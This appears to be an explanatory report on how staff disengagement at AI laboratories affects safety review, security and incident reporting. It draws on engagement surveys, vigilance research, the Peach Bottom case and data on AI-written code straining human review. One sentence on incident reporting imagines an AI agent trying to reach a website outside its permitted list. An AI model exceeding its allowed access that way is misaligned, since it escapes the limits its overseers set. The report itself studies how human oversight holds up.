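# Staff disengagement at AI laboratories and its effects on safety review, security and incident reporting

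## What disengagement and insider risk mean at an AI laboratory

Staff disengagement is the withdrawal of effort and attention by people who stay in their jobs. Employers have mostly worried that it lowers productivity. An AI laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains and releases large AI models. Disengagement there could also affect safety, because several of a laboratory's protections work only if staff pay attention. Staff read test results before a model is released. They decide whether to copy model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, and what a thief would most want) onto an unapproved machine. They also have to notice when something odd has happened overnight and report it.

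Security specialists use the term insider risk for harm that comes from people with legitimate access. Most official definitions can cover a bored reviewer as well as the spies and thieves the term brings to mind, though some fit the reviewer better than others.

### Engagement

The psychologist William Kahn introduced the idea of disengagement at work in a 1990 paper based on counsellors at a summer camp and staff at an architecture firm. He described engaged people as putting themselves into a work role physically, cognitively and emotionally, and disengaged people as withdrawing from the role while still mechanically doing its tasks. He saw this behaviour as changing from one piece of work to the next, so the same person could be engaged on Monday morning and disengaged by the afternoon.

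Kahn named three conditions for engagement: the work has to seem worth the effort (meaningfulness), people have to feel they can be themselves without damage to their standing or career (safety), and they need energy to spare (availability). Psych Safety's *Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work*, a summary of Kahn's paper, cites a 2004 field test by May, Gilson and Harter. At one US insurance company, all three conditions were associated with higher engagement, meaningfulness most strongly. A result from one insurer is weak evidence about AI laboratories, but it suggests checking whether their staff find the work meaningful. Someone who has read two hundred test transcripts in a row without finding a problem may struggle to see the point of reading the next one.

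Later research in occupational health psychology treats engagement as a lasting state of mind. The position paper *Work engagement* (2008) describes it as vigour, dedication and absorption, which roughly mean energy for the work, a sense that it matters, and deep concentration on it. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The difference from Kahn matters for safety because a person who reports plenty of vigour in an annual survey can still put little effort into a particular review.

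*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, a Carnegie Mellon study (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), notes the criticism that "work engagement" combines several older theories. It uses a narrower term, job engagement, for how far people are excited by and absorbed in their work, and treats their feelings about their employer and colleagues separately. In this report, engagement means the energy, attention and commitment a person brings to their work, and safety depends most directly on attention.

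### Burnout, overwork, grievance and dissent

Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of effectiveness, brought on by chronic stress at work. OSHwiki's *Work engagement drivers and effects* describes a disagreement among researchers about how burnout relates to engagement. Maslach and Leiter treat the two as opposite ends of a single scale, while González-Romá and colleagues argue that they are independent. *What Is Work Engagement?* also treats engagement as a distinct concept, though one that tends to fall as burnout rises.

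If burnout and engagement are opposite ends of one scale, a laboratory that looked for burnout and found little could conclude that its staff were engaged. If they are separate scales, it could not, because a person can be rested, free of cynicism, confident in their own competence and no longer trying very hard. Treating them as separate seems safer for an assessor. Burnout and disengagement still overlap. Burned-out people also withdraw effort, and Kahn counted burned-out behaviour among the forms of disengagement.

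Overwork is different from disengagement. A researcher can work seventy hours a week and be completely absorbed in the work. An overworked reviewer may miss a fault because they had twelve minutes for a job that needed an hour. The review log will look the same as if they had spent the full hour not paying attention, which is one reason to check workload before drawing any conclusion about attitude.

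Disgruntlement is a grievance against the employer. Disgruntled employees may put in less effort, but their grievance can also energise them. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes many deliberate insiders as trying to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, or a dismissal. A closely related concept is perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values them and treats them fairly. When Moore and colleagues examined three insider incidents, low perceived support was prominent enough that they made it, rather than job engagement, the focus of their later survey. We can therefore learn less about disengaged insiders from research on disgruntled ones than its frequent use of the word "engagement" might suggest.

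Disagreement with management is distinct from both disengagement and insider risk. An employee who thinks the company is releasing models too quickly may be the most careful reviewer on the team because they expect to find problems. A manager who mistakes dissent for disengagement would put pressure on the people most likely to report problems.

### Exit, voice, loyalty and neglect

All of these conditions can make someone unhappy at work, and the next question is how that person responds. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers and members can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice). He described loyalty as an attachment that holds people back from leaving, which gives complaints more time to work.

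The psychologist Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues turned this into a scheme of four responses, first for couples and then, in a 1988 paper with Farrell, Rogers and Mainous, for employees. They made loyalty a separate response, defined as waiting patiently for things to improve, and added neglect. The responses vary along two axes, from active to passive and from constructive to destructive, where "destructive" means only that the response damages the relationship between worker and employer.

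| | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Voice: raising the problem and trying to fix it | Exit: leaving, or looking for another job |
| Passive | Loyalty: waiting and still doing the work properly | Neglect: letting effort slide, arriving late, making more mistakes |

Outsiders can often see exit and voice. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, he explained his reasons in public posts. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Neglect is harder to see because from a distance it looks much like loyalty. In both cases the person stays, says nothing and keeps approving things. A laboratory with low turnover and few complaints could therefore be full of patient, careful people or of people who stopped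 reading what they approve months ago, and outsiders can't tell which by counting resignations and complaints.

Hirschman also pointed out that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. A wave of resignations might therefore reduce complaints, and managers could mistake the drop for recovery.

Rusbult and her colleagues found that people who had previously been satisfied, and who had more invested in the job, tended towards voice and loyalty rather than exit and neglect. How this applies to AI laboratories is unclear. Many of their staff hold shares or options that vest over several years, an unusual kind of investment. This may give them a reason to care how the company does. It may also lead someone who would otherwise have left to stay until the next vesting date, with little reason to make an effort. I would not expect studies of ordinary workplaces to settle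 which effect is stronger.

Because the scheme starts from dissatisfaction, it also misses lapses of attention that have other causes. For example, a contented engineer who has come to trust an automated checker may stop reading its output carefully.

### Insider risk without malice

CISA defines insider threat as the potential for an insider to use their authorised access to an organisation, or their understanding of it, to harm it. The harm can come from "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts". Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency revised its longer guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, adding material on remote work, AI-enabled deception and staff departures. The guide still covers negligence and unintentional actions as well as malicious conduct, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

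This broad meaning is well established in the United States. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo mainly about AI models as insiders, traces it to a 2012 government definition under which a person may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Britain adopted a broad definition later. Until May 2023, the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, which excluded a careless reviewer. NPSA now counts anyone who has or had authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, and it defines insider risk as the likelihood and impact of harm "because of the action or inaction of an insider".

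A reviewer who opens a file, skims it and signs the form without thinking through the contents may have broken no rule. CISA's examples of negligence are people who know a rule and ignore it, such as someone who lets a stranger follow them through a secure door. NPSA's wording includes "inaction", so it covers the reviewer better than CISA's account of negligence does, although CISA's "complacent" acts come close.

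Intent is also hard to determine. CISA lists deliberate noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures as a form of sabotage, so an engineer who skips a security update might be a saboteur, a negligent employee or someone who forgot. At first, an investigator knows only that the machine lacks the update.

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, whether deliberately, carelessly or by mistake. A deliberate insider is someone who knowingly steals, leaks, sabotages or spies. The broad definition of insider risk seems right for estimating harm, provided nobody uses it to judge character. A model released with a dangerous fault does the same damage whether the reviewer was bored or had taken a bribe, and a laboratory deciding where to spend money on protection needs to consider both possibilities. But a definition this wide can also cover ordinary poor work,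 and a security team may begin to treat tired people as suspects. Moore and colleagues warn that heavy use of monitoring and punishment can alienate staff and make the threat worse.

The available data also cover less than the broad definition does. Carnegie Mellon's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on a collection of more than 3,000 incidents. The collection includes failures to act as well as wrongful acts, but only if a court has convicted the person or found them liable. Lapses such as reading a test report too quickly rarely reach court, so the collection is unlikely to include many of them.

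Security culture is a property of the group. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber security culture principles* (June 2025) defines cyber security culture as colleagues' shared sense of which behaviour is normal and valued at work. An older British definition, in *Security Culture* by NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, refers to shared values. For assessors, a behavioural definition is more useful, covering the habits and expectations that determine whether staff follow security rules when nobody is checking. Engagement and security culture can each be strong where the other is weak. An enthusiastic researcher may copy weights to a personal laptop to finish an experiment over the weekend, while a bored colleague may always lock their screen out of habit because everyone around them does.

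### The three duties

**Safety review** is human examination of a model, test result, code change or launch decision before it goes ahead. Evaluation staff and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its failures) examine what the model does. Engineers approve one another's code. Senior staff weigh the results before a launch. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework assigned an internal Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence and advise the leadership.

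Suppose an automated grader has marked 300 test transcripts as safe and a reviewer has to check 30 of them by hand. A disengaged reviewer opens all 30, reads the first few lines and agrees with the grader. In four of them, the model refuses a dangerous request in its first paragraph but answers it in the fifth. The reviewer misses all four, so the record shows 30 transcripts checked and no disagreements.

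**Everyday security** is the responsibility of everyone with access, including contractors. A security team writes the rules and watches the logs, but it cannot lock other people's screens or make them question an odd request for a password. Managers usually also confirm who on their team still needs access to what. A disengaged manager might approve a quarterly list of forty names without checking it, including a researcher who moved to another project in the spring and can still download the model weights.

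**Reporting** is also everyone's responsibility, since anyone may notice a problem. Reports go to security responders, safety teams, managers or a confidential channel. In its October 2024 scaling policy, for instance, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. A disengaged engineer might see in a log that an AI agent tried to reach a website outside its permitted list, but close the window because the attempt failed and somebody else has presumably noticed. That engineer may never have formed a concern, whereas in the better-known problem of employee silence, a person has a concern but withholds it because speaking up seems pointless or dangerous.

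The same amount of inattention affects incident reporting and security differently. Suppose three people each have a 10 per cent chance of lapsing, independently of the others. If all three saw the same incident and one report is enough, the laboratory misses it only when all three lapse, which happens 0.1 per cent of the time. If each guards a separate way into the same system and one lapse is enough to expose it, the chance of exposure is 27 per cent. Doubling the individual rate to 20 per cent raises the chance of a missed report eightfold, to 0.8 per cent, and the chance of exposure to 49 per cent. Safety review can follow either pattern, depending on whether several people check the same thing or divide the work between them.

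These figures are only illustrative, and they make the laboratory look better than it is because they assume that colleagues lapse independently. Colleagues share a manager, a workload and a mood. If they tend to lapse together, having three witnesses may be little better than having one.

Before relying on evidence from other industries, an assessor should search for studies that measured staff engagement against review quality, security practice or reporting at an AI developer. We have not found one, but we did not search specifically for one, so such a study may exist. The studies of engagement described above took place in a summer camp, an architecture firm and an insurance company. Their concepts apply fairly well to a laboratory, but the relationships they measured may not hold there. Many laboratory staff chose the work because they think the stakes are high, which could help them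 stay attentive or make it harder for them to admit when they no longer are.

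## How to measure engagement among laboratory staff

Employers usually measure engagement by asking staff how they feel about their work. A laboratory can use an existing questionnaire, since psychologists and polling firms have tested several on large numbers of people. None was designed for people who review AI models, though, and they all depend on what employees are willing to admit.

### The Utrecht Work Engagement Scale

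Academic researchers use the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale (UWES) more than any other measure of engagement. Its 17 statements, such as "My job inspires me", measure vigour, dedication and absorption. Respondents say how often they feel that way, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day), and the score is the average of their answers. *The Measurement of Work Engagement With a Short Questionnaire* (Schaufeli, Bakker and Salanova, 2006) shortened the scale to nine statements, using answers from 14,521 people in ten countries.

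The short version is statistically reliable. Its internal consistency, or how closely a person's answers to the different statements agree, ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 across the ten countries, above the usual standard of 0.80. When people took it twice, a year apart, their scores correlated at 0.64 in Australia and 0.73 in Norway.

Researchers disagree about whether the scale measures three things or one. *Work Engagement among Rescue Workers*, a study of the Portuguese version, describes a review of 21 analyses by Kulikowski. Six favoured three factors, six favoured one, eight found no difference and one supported neither. Schaufeli and colleagues suggest using the total score for practical purposes, which seems sensible for a laboratory too. But staff who joined because they think AI is important may keep saying that they are proud of their work long after their energy for it has gone, so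 vigour is worth looking at separately if the group is large enough.

The larger problem is that none of the statements is about a particular task. An engineer could score highly because their own experiments absorb them, yet rush through code reviews to get back to the experiments.

*Utrecht Work Engagement Scale* (Schaufeli and Bakker, 2004), the questionnaire's manual, gives average scores that an assessor can use to judge whether a score is low. For the nine-item version, the average is 3.74 in Dutch and 4.05 across other languages. The manual also sorts individual scores into bands from "very low" to "very high", but its bands for other languages repeat the Dutch figures, so an English-speaking laboratory should use only the group average. Even that average is an imperfect comparison, because it comes from convenience samples with many teachers and police officers. The questionnaire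 is free for non-commercial research, but a company using it on its own staff would need written permission.

### The Maslach Burnout Inventory

The general version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI) has 16 items and takes 10 to 15 minutes. It gives separate scores for exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy, which is a person's sense of being effective at work. *How to Measure Burnout Accurately and Ethically* (Maslach and Leiter, 2021) warns against adding the three scores together, because very different combinations can produce the same total.

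Maslach and Leiter sort people into five profiles. People who score high only on exhaustion are "overextended", and those who score high only on cynicism are "disengaged". The disengaged profile is useful here because it identifies people who have grown distant from their work without being worn out by it. But it measures an attitude, and a cynical reviewer may still do careful work. The profiles also seem to have different causes. Maslach and Leiter report that overextended people mainly have a workload problem, while disengaged people tend to report problems with fairness or recognition.

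Older studies often labelled people "high" in burnout if they scored in the top third. Mind Garden's *The Problem with Cut-Offs for the Maslach Burnout Inventory* (2018) explains that the test's developers withdrew those cut-offs in 2016 because they had no diagnostic validity. The newer profiles also depend on a comparison group. A person counts as high in cynicism if they score more than 1.25 standard deviations above the group's average. If a laboratory uses its own staff as the group, and scores follow a bell curve, about 11 per cent of them will be "high" every year, even if the whole company becomes more cynical. The laboratory should instead take its boundaries from an outside population or its own first survey, and keep them fixed.

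Shorter questionnaires are appealing when staff are busy, and there is some support for shortening the UWES. *Ikigai as a Personal Resource for Work Engagement*, a study of German nursing trainees, cites data from five countries in which a three-item version had an internal consistency of 0.77 to 0.85. In *MBI*, Maslach, Jackson and colleagues advise against shortening the burnout inventory because a few items cannot support the profiles and should never be used to assess an individual. The advice appears on the website of the company that sells the full test, but the statistical point is sound.

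A laboratory probably needs both a burnout questionnaire and an engagement questionnaire. Schaufeli and colleagues found a median correlation of −0.58 between burnout and engagement when they counted professional efficacy as part of engagement. Each therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other, which supports treating them as separate.

### Gallup's Q12 and its benchmark

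The polling company Gallup measures engagement with twelve statements, known as the Q12, which are more about working conditions than mood, such as whether people know what is expected of them and whether their opinions count. Gallup uses a proprietary formula to classify employees as engaged, not engaged or actively disengaged. Many employers instead report "percent favourable", a looser measure that counts everyone who agrees or strongly agrees.

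Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that 31 per cent of US employees were engaged in the first half of 2026, 18 per cent were actively disengaged and the remaining 51 per cent were in between. The engaged share had reached 36 per cent in 2020. Worldwide, 20 per cent of employees were engaged in 2025, according to Gallup's *Global Employee Engagement Falls to Lowest Level Since 2020* (2026).

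A laboratory should be careful about comparing itself with these numbers. It cannot reproduce the formula from its own survey, and outside researchers have had trouble checking it. According to the web page *Analyses (Construct and Criterion-related Validation)*, Gallup would not share item-level or person-level data with a team that wanted to use the Q12 in a validation study. The share of people counted as engaged also depends heavily on the cutoff. In Schaufeli and Bakker's Dutch-language data, about 46 per cent of people averaged 4 or more on the nine-item scale, which means feeling engaged at least once a week. That is about one and a half times the American figure, but the two come from different questions and cutoffs, so the gap does not show that Dutch speakers are more engaged.

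The national average is also probably too low a benchmark for a technology company. Gallup found engagement six points higher in organisations that had adopted AI, though it says the mix of industries may explain some of the gap. Among workers who used AI often, had a clear plan for it and had a supportive manager, 53 per cent were engaged. A laboratory that scored 40 per cent would be above the national average but below this group. Its own score from a year earlier is a better comparison than either.

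### What outsiders know about AI developers

The large AI laboratories do not appear to publish engagement scores, so outsiders rely on indirect signs. The best-known figures concern retention. SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm, estimated that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

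According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, these figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI were much smaller. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that small headcounts and short histories make retention at those two companies hard to assess. Hiring and retention can also change quickly. In August 2026, Fortune reported an analysis by the data company Zeki Data in which OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining engineering talent and Google DeepMind was losing it.

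Even an accurate retention rate would not distinguish loyal staff from those who stay but neglect their work, and high pay can keep a disengaged person in the job. Fortune (2025) describes companies retaining elite researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements, which limit where someone can work after leaving.

Pay does not fully explain retention. TechRepublic reports that Anthropic had the highest retention even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match Meta's salaries. Staff may have stayed because they were committed to the work or because they expected their shares to become much more valuable.

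How well turnover measures engagement also depends on the job market. CXM's *Employee Engagement is Sliding and Productivity is Paying the Price*, a trade-press account of Gallup's research, says that disengaged employees leave when jobs are plentiful but stay and do less when jobs are scarce. A well-known researcher can probably leave at any time, but a recruiter or an IT administrator at the same laboratory may not be able to, since SignalFire (2026) puts technology hiring at 75 per cent of its pre-pandemic level. Low turnover among support staff may therefore hide disengagement, which matters for security because some of them have access to sensitive systems.

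Evidence on working hours is mostly anecdotal. In February 2025, according to press reports of an internal memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the most productive level, and complained that a small number were doing the bare minimum. Leaders of AI developers rarely mention disengagement, but this was one executive's impression. A few months later, reports described many OpenAI staff working about 80 hours a week, and the company largely closed for a week so that they could rest. The closure suggests that managers were worried about exhaustion, but it doesn't show how many people were burned out. Long hours are also weak evidence of how carefully staff read transcripts after reviewing many in a day.

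Share sales and vesting terms are even harder to interpret. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Such a sale weakens the financial reason to stay, so those who remain may do so because they like the work, or because they hold more unvested shares. OpenAI also reportedly dropped its rule that new employees had to stay six months before any shares vested. This makes it easier for an unhappy recruit to leave early, but makes little difference to someone three years in who is waiting for more shares to vest. An assessor can use vesting dates to see who has a strong financial reason to stay, but would have to find out separately whether those people are still paying attention to their work.

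### Running a survey

Everyone with access, including contractors, should receive the survey because they all have security and reporting duties. The laboratory can group the answers by type of work: model evaluation and red-teaming, engineering, security, and everything else. Staff who do little safety review serve as a comparison group for the reviewers. If engagement falls equally in every group, the cause is more likely to be company-wide than specific to review work.

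A reasonable schedule would be the nine-item UWES every six months and the full MBI once a year. Scores a year apart are only moderately correlated, so last year's survey is a poor guide to how people feel now, but monthly surveys would mostly annoy people. A question about whether reviewers have enough time to do the job properly would also help, since overwork and inattention can produce the same signs. Questions about willingness to raise concerns need separate treatment.

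Maslach and Leiter suggest using an outside surveyor as an intermediary between staff and management. This matters more at an AI laboratory than at most companies because a foreign intelligence service could use a file of named employees who feel cynical about their employer to find potential recruits. The surveyor should keep the raw answers, give the laboratory only grouped results, and delete the answers on an agreed date. Neither line managers nor the insider-risk team should be able to see individual scores. Maslach and Leiter consider it unethical to use burnout scores to single people out, and staff who suspected this was happening would soon learn to give positive answers regardless of how they felt.

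Tracking the same people from one survey to the next makes changes easier to detect, but it requires a code that links each person's answers. The code makes the survey confidential rather than anonymous, and the invitation should describe it that way.

People who don't answer the survey may be disengaged, but they may also be overworked, on leave or suspicious of it. The simplest approach is to work out how much they could change the result. Suppose 28 of 40 people reply and 21 of them, or 75 per cent, answer favourably. The true share could be anywhere from 52.5 per cent, if all 12 non-respondents would have answered unfavourably, to 82.5 per cent, if they would all have answered favourably. With a range that wide, a reported fall from 75 to 70 per cent means little. A sharp drop in one department's response rate is worth discussing with the department, but nobody should try to identify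 the people who didn't reply.

Maslach and Leiter also insist that organisations share survey results with the staff who responded. Staff who hear nothing back may become more cynical, and they have less reason to fill in the next survey.

### A safety team of eight

Suppose a team of eight reviews dangerous-capability tests. In spring, six agree that they are enthusiastic about their job, a favourable share of 75 per cent. In autumn, five agree, and the share falls to 62.5 per cent. One person's changed answer looks like a serious decline on a chart.

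Small changes like this are common. If each person had a 10 per cent chance of giving a different answer in autumn for some passing reason, such as a bad night's sleep, the team's score would move by at least 12.5 percentage points about half the time, with no real change in engagement.

Average UWES scores use more information than the share of favourable answers, but they have the same problem. The margins of error in the table are 95 per cent ranges, calculated from the spread of scores in Schaufeli and Bakker's data for languages other than Dutch. They assume that respondents are a random sample.

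| People answering | Effect of one changed answer on the favourable share | Margin of error on the average UWES score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 points | ±1.0 |
| 20 | 5 points | ±0.6 |
| 40 | 2.5 points | ±0.4 |
| 100 | 1 point | ±0.2 |

A team average of 3.5 is 0.55 below the manual's average of 4.05, but with eight people that gap could easily be due to chance. If 40 people across five similar teams averaged 3.5, the gap would be larger than the margin of error and worth investigating. However, pooling teams can hide a low score in one team behind higher scores in the other four. Averaging several surveys of the same eight people avoids this and reduces the effect of someone answering after a bad night, but it takes a year or more and can hide a recent change.

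Reporting the small team's score separately can also reveal how its members answered. If all eight answer unfavourably, their manager knows what each of them said. A departure can also reveal an answer. If six of the eight answer favourably in spring, one person leaves, and six of the remaining seven answer favourably in autumn, then the person who left gave one of the two unfavourable answers, provided nobody else changed theirs. If the laboratory withholds the team's score but publishes results for the whole department and for every other team in it, readers can work out the missing score by subtraction.

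Publishing results only for groups with at least ten responses would be a sensible starting point, though this threshold is a judgement and not a research finding. The surveyor should apply the same rule to written comments, because colleagues can often recognise the writer's style. For a team of eight, the laboratory will usually learn more by checking a sample of the team's reviews than by sending another questionnaire.

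## How to tell whether safety review is still careful

A careless review can produce complete records, so an assessor needs other ways to check whether a team still catches faults. Reviewers can miss more faults for several reasons, most of which also affect people who care about their work.

### How review declines while the records stay complete

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a clock-like device for occasional double steps of its hand, and they got worse at noticing these after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

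Researchers still disagree about why this happens. People may get worse at telling a target from the background, become more reluctant to report one when they are unsure, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once. Reluctance is probably the easiest for a laboratory to treat, because the laboratory can let reviewers flag a doubtful item without proving that anything is wrong.

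People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of rare targets. The effect seems to get worse as targets become rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

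One explanation is that people who rarely find anything start to answer more quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their answers. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers did not eliminate the problem. An "undo" button on the approval page would therefore be an improvement that is easy to add, but it would not be enough on its own.

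In these experiments, people looked at pictures and dials. Someone reviewing code or a test transcript also has to understand it, which may keep them more alert or tire them sooner. The effect probably runs in the same direction at a laboratory, where most of what reviewers read is harmless, but the percentages may differ.

Earlier approvals can also make people less careful. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee used to review code less rigorously if the author usually wrote code that worked. The practice is sensible, but the interviewee had stopped relying on it because an author's reputation means little when an AI model may have written the code. Another described colleagues who pass on whatever an AI agent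 produced and expect other people to check it, which means nobody reads the code if the reviewer assumes that the author already has.

Automated checks can have the same effect, and they also make the remaining faults rarer. Suppose a thousand changes contain 20 faults and an automated checker removes 18 of them. The human reviewer then has to find two faults among 982 changes, after seeing the checker be right about almost everything. The laboratory is still much safer with the checker, but it should not assume that its reviewers catch the same proportion of faults as before.

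Reviewers do not always defer to software, though. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined 1,760 screening observations in which an AI system read the images before a second reader did. The second reader missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of them, but it had flagged the other 13, and the second reader dismissed those warnings. The 32 shared misses might reflect deference, or those cancers might have been hard for anyone to see.

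### What disengagement adds

Committed experts make many of the same mistakes. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Even with the extra cases, only about 1 per cent of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

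The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but low motivation is an unlikely explanation. Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists had more reason to try hard in the clinic, where they thought they were examining real patients.

Motivation still has some effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding people unequally for different targets made them better at detecting rare ones, although rarity affected their performance more than reward did. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people in Mackworth's tests struggled to keep their attention high for more than two hours.

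A disengaged reviewer would presumably have all these problems and some others. They might approve a change without opening it, decide that a doubtful result isn't worth an argument, or not bother to tell anyone that the queue is too long. But you couldn't tell from a count of missed faults which of these had happened.

An assessor can investigate why reviewers miss faults by changing the conditions of the work. If the same people catch many more faults after a break, or when they have half as many items to read, workload and task design are the likely causes. If they still miss obvious faults in short sessions with plenty of time, the cause may be lack of effort, lack of training or unclear instructions. The assessor can also compare two teams with similar work and similar queues. If the team with the lower engagement score catches faults at a lower rate, disengagement becomes a more plausible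 explanation.

Better performance in an announced test does not prove that someone had been slacking. The radiologists did much better when they knew they were in a study, and nothing suggests that they were disengaged in the clinic.

### Peach Bottom

By 1987, inattention had clearly become normal at the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 24 March that year, a regional office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later, the NRC ordered the only reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. Its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) states that control room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or been otherwise inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the overnight shift.

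*NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, a Los Angeles Times report, says that three of the four people running a nuclear plant were asleep at once on at least two occasions. Another time, several operators were playing video games. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that plant managers either knew about this and condoned it or should have known. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine. The NRC also proposed fines for 33 present or former operators, according to *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*, also in the Los Angeles Times.

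According to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA, the NRC's annual report in June 1986 described the operators as well qualified, with a positive attitude towards nuclear safety. That may have been accurate at the time, since the sleeping the NRC later confirmed could have started afterwards. Either way, the NRC's good impression of staff attitudes gave little warning of the problem. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that after the shutdown the NRC allowed inspections of commercial plants without advance notice.

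*Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes reactor operators who deliberately slept on duty and managers who tolerated it. Why they did so is less clear, and night work and monotony may also have contributed. Watching a reactor is also a different job from reviewing AI models, and operators' lapses are much easier to see.

### Pressure on review at AI developers

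AI models now write much of the code that AI developers have to review. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. That figure is the company's own and does not measure how carefully anyone read the code.

The most detailed measurements of what happens to review come from a mid-sized business-software firm rather than an AI laboratory. The firm's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before it joins the main codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

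The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share covered by automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

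The figures for individual reviewers suggest that this pattern does not come from staff losing interest. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after the change, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done about as much careful reviewing as before and approved most of the extra work with little scrutiny.

The company had no obvious increase in faults. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals do not capture every defect or incident. The automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, or the faults may not yet have come to light.

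Heavy workloads may also cause disengagement. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 42 per cent of developers said they felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13 per cent said less often. More than half said code review drained them more than before, and a similar share said they had less patience and focus for it. Only about 9 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers, and those unhappy with code review may have been more likely to respond. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, possibly because the people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

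Evidence about safety review inside the large AI laboratories is weaker. An account of pressure to ship products, such as the one WIRED published about OpenAI in August 2026, can help an assessor decide where to look, but it cannot show how many faults reviewers catch.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that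 nobody disputes this division by subject, and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

An assessor would learn more from finding out who looks at the results for all the subjects together before a launch, and how much time they have, than from settling whether the team still exists. The Financial Times also reported that several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including a safety leader, Johannes Heidecke. Such departures can weaken review even if everyone who remains is fully committed.

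### Repeated training errors at Anthropic

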